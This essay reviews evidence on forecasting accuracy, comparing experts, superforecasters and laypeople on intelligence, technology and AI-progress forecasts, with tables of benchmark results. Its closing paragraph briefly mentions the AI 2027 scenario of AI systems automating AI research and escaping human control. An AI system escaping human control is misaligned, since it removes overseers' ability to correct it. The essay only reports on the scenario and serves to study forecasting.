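Analysts in one Canadian government unit recorded their forecasts as numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa, and had outside experts determine what had happened. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074.

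That score can be split into three parts. They are the uncertainty of the events, the forecasters' success at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their error in calibration:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is the score from forecasting the overall frequency every time. The analysts cut it by about three-quarters by distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, whereas the best forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

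Mandel and Barnes showed that using the formula to push forecasts away from 50% would have corrected most of this. With *a* at 2.2, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction.

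The analysts may have had easier questions than Tetlock's experts because they wrote their own. One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, a safe prediction for most pairs of countries. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, because the analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that coders rated as harder. But nobody outside the unit answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the study whether the analysts were better than laypeople or superforecasters.

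The unit's working methods probably helped. Analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, and they usually consulted colleagues and other officials before finishing a report. The military officers and officials in Friedman's survey, who answered alone and from intuition, were badly overconfident. The questions were too different for a strict comparison, but people with similar careers plausibly judge much better when someone will challenge their numbers. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 other forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

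### Professors, students and the public

Few tournaments include both experts and laypeople, but several studies of social science and medicine do. DellaVigna and Pope (*Predicting Experimental Results*, 2016) asked academics to predict the results of an online experiment. Nearly 10,000 people had done a simple task under 18 conditions, such as various rates of pay or a comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the results for three conditions and predicted the average score in each of the other 15.

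The 208 economists and psychologists who answered were individually off by 8% on average. The average of their forecasts was off by 5%, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just five people's forecasts also improved accuracy a lot.

As individuals, the academics predicted the scores better than undergraduates and MBA students did, and much better than online workers. But all the groups were equally good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. The average ranking of 762 online workers had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Laypeople were poor at judging how hard people would work in general, but they knew which incentives would work better. A government choosing between two versions of a letter needs only a correct ranking. People answering surveys on AI risk have to give a probability, which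 is the kind of answer laypeople found harder.

Full professors and frequently cited researchers were, if anything, slightly less accurate than other academics, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The academics had expected the reverse. People's accuracy on one condition predicted their accuracy on the rest better than their credentials did. Using measures of this kind, along with effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope selected the fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students who seemed likely to be most accurate. This group beat the academics by 15%.

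In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues found a larger gap between experts and the public. They asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of German adults to predict what share of Germans would want more spending on schools. The professors predicted 65% on average and the public 47%, while the true figure was 77%. The professors also better predicted how the answers would change when people learned what the government already spent. Specialists in the economics of education had little or no advantage over other economists, much as in Tetlock's study.

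Grewenig and colleagues describe the professors' forecasts as close to the truth, which is generous for an error of 12 points. Paying an extra euro for accuracy improved the public's forecasts, and so did telling people that 78% had wanted more spending in a similar survey in 2019. But people who had read that number still predicted only 53% on average, when repeating it would have left them off by one point. This resembles the neglect of base rates that Tversky and Kahneman described, and it suggests that laypeople could easily gain part of the experts' advantage.

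Experts also predicted the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic better than the public did, though neither group did well. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four numbers about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. For each number, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so a well calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. Laypeople, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test, were less accurate and worse calibrated. Because all four questions were about the same pandemic, one surprise could make every answer wrong, so the study is weaker evidence of experts' usual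 calibration than a study with four unrelated questions would be.

Social scientists had no such advantage when they forecast social trends. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) asked teams of researchers for a year of monthly forecasts on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. The teams had data on past trends, and many could update their forecasts halfway through. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the particular subject, used past data and kept their models simple. The first of these findings conflicts with DellaVigna and Pope's, so it is unclear when knowledge of the exact subject helps.

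### Forecasts by AI systems

By 2026 some people claimed that the best AI systems could forecast as well as superforecasters, though this is disputed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, still ranked superforecasters ahead of the best language model, with Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101, and expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026. A month later, the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its own system had equalled superforecasters on that test, though it did worse than the prices on heavily traded prediction markets. A fair comparison is difficult because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024. A newer system must either answer different questions, which may be easier, or answer the old ones without seeing anything published since. Because the questions resolve soon, even a clear win wouldn't show that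 an AI system can forecast events decades away or judge the risks from AI.

### Short horizons and clear outcomes

Human forecasters have proved their skill mostly on a narrow range of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions in the project's forecasting tournament generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% is forecasting over a period at least seventy times as long, and giving a probability well below that range.

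Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at longer range. Gardner and Tetlock noted in 2011 that weather forecasters, though well calibrated, did little better than a coin toss when forecasting more than a week ahead. A forecaster can stay calibrated at that range by admitting that she doesn't know, but such forecasts are of little use for planning.

A forecast also needs a clear outcome before it can be scored. Specialists in the Canadian intelligence unit attached numbers to their forecasts for government readers, which were mostly about events within a year. In about 20% of cases, coders still couldn't say definitely whether the event had happened, usually because the forecast was too vague. A forecast that AI will cause "large-scale harm" would be at least as hard to score unless the forecaster specified how much harm, by when, and how to establish that AI caused it.

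## Old technology forecasts checked against events

Forecasting tournaments haven't existed long enough to test forecasts over several decades, so researchers usually study such forecasts by grading old predictions. This is harder than scoring a tournament because few of the forecasters gave probabilities and many didn't give a date. Most of these studies also leave out laypeople, so they can show how often experts were right but not whether laypeople would have done worse.

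### Why one study found 14% and another found 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded predictions of the year in which technological events would happen. They counted a forecast as right if its error was at most 30% of the time horizon, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would count if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years in either direction for a 20-year forecast.

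Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but methods that collected expert opinion did best when forecasts were judged only on whether the event happened, regardless of date. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. However, quantitative methods need past data, and technologies with long records may be easier to predict by any method.

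The forecasters usually got the dates wrong, but their forecasts were too early about as often as too late, so a simple correction such as adding five years to every forecast wouldn't have helped.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army project, a book on the future of warfare and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average grade was 0.76 out of 1.

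The two studies judged forecasts by very different rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, at any time up to 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a full system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. If someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct. Under Fye's rule, the drone would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts more than 20 years ahead, which were the kind Kott and Perconti wanted to study.

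The 0.76 also depends on how half marks are treated. The share of correct predictions is 81% if those with half marks count as right and 73% if they don't. Kott and Perconti also judged that 89% of the predictions pointed to research areas that were still active and promising. That is a weak test, because an army can keep a research area active by funding it.

These figures all exclude technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti describe as the most serious limitation of their study. The omission would matter a great deal for AI risk, since a danger that experts never thought of could do more harm than one they wrongly predicted.

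The subject of a prediction made a large difference. Predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An older set of forecasts shows a similar gap. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, which suggests that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But the panel gave that rating to about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication. Albright attributes this to the steadily falling cost and growing power of computing, both already under way in 1967.

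### How graders change the hit rate

Graders can disagree widely about the same predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so he asked Arb Research, Leech and Yagudin's consultancy, to check some old predictions. Arb graded predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

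The results appear in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He left out predictions that Arb had graded as ambiguous or near misses. The last three columns of the table show each writer's hit rate with these predictions left out, counted as wrong, or counted as right. All of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead, though Arb often had to guess the horizon because most had no clear date.

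| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Left out | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

These percentages mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would travel through time. Of the predictions that Arb rated as difficult and could clearly grade, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 out of 17.

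In *Futurist predictions*, the engineer Dan Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists much more harshly, counting a prediction as right only if it came true as written. Nobody with enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% on a list of predictions that an admirer had claimed were 86% right.

Luu also criticised Karnofsky's use of another set of Kurzweil's predictions, made in 1999 about 2019. Volunteers had rated 105 of them on a five-point scale from true to false. Across all the predictions, 12% of ratings were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objected that raters had chosen which predictions to skip, so some predictions counted more than others. When he instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

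His method has a drawback too, because averaging puts a prediction near the middle of the scale when raters disagree, so fewer predictions count as true or false. The share rated false also fell, from 52% to about 30%. Still, by either method, many more of Kurzweil's predictions were false than true.

Vague wording gives a grader even more freedom. Arb marked as right a statement that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu wouldn't have graded it, because no outcome could have proved it false. In a small experiment described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model grade predictions from one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on only 7 of the 10 predictions that matched, even after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

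Numerical forecasts would avoid much of this trouble. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Two graders might disagree about whether the forecast was a success, but both could see that it was about 4% too high.

Karnofsky argues that even if today's forecasts about advanced AI are no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's, that is good enough to take them seriously. This is reasonable for a warning of disaster, since people should prepare for many disasters that probably won't happen. But a writer's hit rate isn't the probability that his next prediction will come true, because the hit rate depends on which predictions he chose to make. Luu reports that Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people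 with extreme views. Someone who predicted only large, surprising changes could know just as much and have a much lower hit rate.

Luu thinks the better forecasters had deep knowledge of their subject. His examples include Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9 predictions right on a strict reading and 7 or 8 on a lenient one. But Luu picked these people from memory because he already thought they had done well, and most of Yegge's predictions covered only the next five to ten years. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft also knew the industry, yet he said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

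### Wind power and experience curves

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to check than most old predictions, because experts give a number that can later be compared with the real cost. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 leading wind experts how costs would change (*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*). Over the next five years, costs fell far more than the experts had predicted. In a newer survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and Seel, 2021), experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 survey had predicted.

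Only the first five years of the 2015 forecast can be compared with real costs. For 2050, it can only be compared with a newer forecast, which could turn out to be too optimistic. Still, the short-term error was large and the survey's overall prediction was too pessimistic, so asking more of the same experts probably wouldn't have fixed it. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies showing that many projections for other energy technologies, especially solar panels and batteries, are still too pessimistic. Technology forecasts in general may be too early as often as too late, as Fye and colleagues found, but forecasts within one field can still be biased.

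A simple model can do better. An experience curve assumes that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If total production grows from *x*₀ to *x*, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction *L*, the new cost is

*C*₀ × (1 − *L*)ᵏ, where *k* = log₂(*x*/*x*₀)

Here *C*₀ is the starting cost and *k* is the number of doublings. If costs fall by 20% per doubling and production grows eightfold, which is three doublings, the cost drops to 0.8³, or about 51%, of *C*₀. Meng and colleagues (2021) found that such models had forecast energy costs better than experts did, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. To predict the cost in a particular year, though, a forecaster also has to predict how much people will have built by then.

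Experts can still help by rating a technology's characteristics. The same paper describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who had experts rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed. The researchers then used data on similar technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The actual costs were already known when the researchers ran this test, so it doesn't show that the method can predict future costs. But the result fits the older finding that formulas often combine information better than experts do, even when the experts supply the information.

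### Nuclear weapons and national borders

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked his political experts to estimate the chance of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed the forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. They chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, because both usually change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders.

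*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that the forecasts came from participants in Tetlock's earlier project, so the generalists were probably experts in other fields, not laypeople. The nuclear result is therefore evidence that specialists can make better long-range forecasts than other well-informed people.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that their findings undercut two common claims: that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead. They still accept that events tend to be harder to predict the further ahead they are, but argue that the difficulty grows faster for some subjects than for others.

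Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs they can recognise. Borders often change because a state collapses or loses a war, which may be harder to predict. But only Pakistan and North Korea have tested a first nuclear weapon since 1988, so forecasts about a few countries could account for much of the specialists' advantage.

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, in ways that researchers can observe, specialists in AI risk might have a similar advantage. Their advantage would be smaller if a catastrophe depended mainly on a sudden political crisis.

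### Human-level AI in about twenty years

In their 2012 analysis, Armstrong and Sotala took predictions of human-level AI from a larger collection of statements going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Any of those predictions made before 1995 had proved wrong by 2020, because human-level AI had not arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like old predictions that had already failed. Their mistake in comparing experts with non-experts doesn't affect the cluster, which appears when all the predictors are counted together. But the data have other weaknesses. People who expect human-level AI soon are probably more likely to publish a date, and Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce each statement, however vague, to a single year.

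An honest forecaster could say every year that human-level AI is 20 years away, so repeating that forecast doesn't by itself show that people choose 20 years because it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong. If she thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. Her median estimate is then always 20 years away, however long she has already waited. But she can't reasonably keep the same 3.4% decade after decade, because each decade without human-level AI is some evidence for a lower annual chance.

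Other forecasters have moved their dates in a similar way. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would start rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 13 years away. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". His case shows that a scientist can be confidently wrong about a catastrophe, but we can't infer from one famous case how often such warnings fail.

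### What predicted accuracy better than credentials

The evidence that shorter horizons and quantitative methods improve accuracy is stronger than the evidence that credentials do. Tetlock's specialists had an advantage on one of two topics, and the wind experts made a large error despite their standing in the field. Kott and Perconti decided not to compare their five sources, partly because grading a novelist on accuracy seemed unfair. Nobody in these studies asked experts and laypeople the same long-range technology questions, so credentials could help more than they appear to.

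Trend data helped most when forecasters had measured the trend correctly. Kurzweil based his forecast on the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu found that the real gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Plotting the figures would have shown that the gains weren't speeding up.

Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still misjudge its consequences. The business futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have a huge number of them in their homes by 2005. Similarly, a forecaster can correctly predict how well an AI system will do on a test but misjudge what people will do with it. Computing is one of the fields where long-range forecasts have done best, which is some reason to trust trend-based forecasts of AI capabilities. It is a much weaker reason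 to trust forecasts of catastrophe, which also depend on how people and institutions respond.

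## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Since 2021, several projects have collected numerical forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do by given dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the accuracy of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Most people in all three groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The experts were usually more accurate than the superforecasters, but they sometimes overestimated progress.

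### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Some accounts, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts.

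*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them debate, and asked everyone to forecast again. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours taking part.

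By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. Some of this gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

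Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than picking the better group would have. But even the medians didn't beat the trend rule, and the evidence that they beat the no-change rule was weak.

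### Four results that favoured the experts

Experts and superforecasters differed much more on AI than in their overall scores. Three questions were about benchmarks: MATH (problems from maths competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

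| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how far each result should shift our trust from the superforecasters' predictions to the experts'. If we had trusted both groups equally beforehand, the Olympiad result alone would put the odds at 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which looks decisive.

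But we can multiply the ratios only if the four results were independent, and they all depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all four results happen if language models improve quickly and none happens otherwise. If an expert gives fast improvement a 25% chance and a superforecaster gives it 10%, the first result moves the odds to 2.5 to 1 in the expert's favour. The other three add nothing, because the first already guaranteed them. The four real results weren't that closely correlated, but together they are still much weaker evidence than 65 to 1.

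The same dependence makes it harder to show that the experts were biased. If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied about a 0.2% chance of all four happening. If the results tended to occur together, that chance could have been as high as 8.6%, the lowest probability the experts gave to any one of them. Events to which a well calibrated forecaster gives an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve times. For the superforecasters, the highest possible chance is 2.3%, or about once in 43.

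Neither group forecast the Olympiad result well. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6%, for a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for a score of 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Experts also expected more progress in clean energy than superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

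The experts' lead on AI may therefore be partly due to a selection effect. People who expect a lot from a technology are more likely to work on it, and their optimism makes them look well informed when progress is fast and naive when it is slow. But the clean energy experts were different people, so the AI experts might still have known something that superforecasters didn't.

### Earlier contests on the same benchmark

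Forecasters had already underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark before XPT began. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest with prizes for predicting benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in Steinhardt's comparisons between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. We would expect this pattern if people learn from quick feedback and specialists interpret it better. However, two rounds are too few to confirm this, and a change in who took part could also explain the improvement.

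### A panel that forecasts every month

XPT participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they might have been unusually unprepared for what followed. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025, when the rapid improvement of language models was widely known.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the panel's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had stuck with demanding studies before. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and it also ties rewards on some short-term questions to accuracy.

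Volunteers for such a panel may differ from people who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some people's answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as how interesting people find AI.

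In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compared many of the panel's forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The table shows three of the panel's questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. A time horizon, as measured by the research group METR, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert.

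| Question | Experts' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The experts' error on FrontierMath for 2025 was fairly minor. LEAP asks people for a range as well as a median. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, and the actual score was just below that, within the middle half of the range. The longer-range forecasts were much worse. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but according to Todd's figures, AI passed 93% more than four years before then. Superforecasters made similar forecasts to the experts. The public's median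 forecast for 2030 was 50%.

The coding forecast also missed by a wide margin, though the small test set makes this result less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. A model that solves only 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more right about 5% of the time. Because many companies are testing many models, one of them might well reach 33% by luck.

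Todd gives a higher figure than the institute, 53% by the end of 2025. He also says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If he meant 2025, he was about 8 points too low, a much smaller error than his article suggests. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the errors, but his figures need checking before anyone uses them to rank forecasters.

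The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to the long-run rate METR had reported in 2025 and slower than the trend since 2024.

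Todd's explanation of his errors probably applies to others too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so forecasts made this way will be far too low once scores begin to climb.

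Superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI progress. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters therefore do not always predict slower progress than experts.

The two groups still disagree on other questions. In 2025, experts expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and superforecasters expected 8%. Driverless vehicles provided about 0.3% at the end of 2024. This question may test the groups better than one about another maths benchmark, because the answer also depends on regulators, costs, weather and what customers want.

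### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts asks a much larger and less committed group of researchers when AI will reach particular milestones. Researchers in the first survey, in 2016, made errors in both directions. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models could do this several years earlier. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but robots couldn't do this by then.

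The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several more milestones by 2028, such as fine-tuning a large language model (adapting it with further training) without help. AI systems were already doing smaller tasks of this kind by the end of 2025, though it is debatable whether those meet the milestone's description.

The researchers' largest error may be about mathematics. According to Todd, an ESPAI survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved another, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, and Todd says confirmation could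 take years. If the proof holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

LEAP's experts were closer, giving a median probability of 60% in 2025 that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Part of the difference between the two surveys is due to wording, because LEAP's question also counted help and so was easier to satisfy.

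### Forecasters who came closer

People who already expect fast progress might do better than a broad panel of experts. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

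| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
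| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests may partly explain the overestimate. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a system might have had difficulty scoring much above 84% without cheating.

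The two groups started from different scores on FrontierMath, so their forecasts don't show that these readers knew more than LEAP's experts. The AI Digest survey gave a starting score of 24%, while LEAP, which used results from Epoch AI's own tests, gave 19%. The readers forecast a gain of 16 points over a whole year and the experts forecast 12 points over roughly half a year, so the experts expected faster progress.

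The revenue forecasts also started from a number that was too low. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on old data for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same growth rate from the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

Forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were slightly less accurate about AI progress in 2025 than those who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance. A year's benchmark scores therefore did little to show whose long-range view was right, even among forecasters who were paying close attention.

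*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and escape human control. When Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the things it could measure had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70% to 90%. AI revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion that month.

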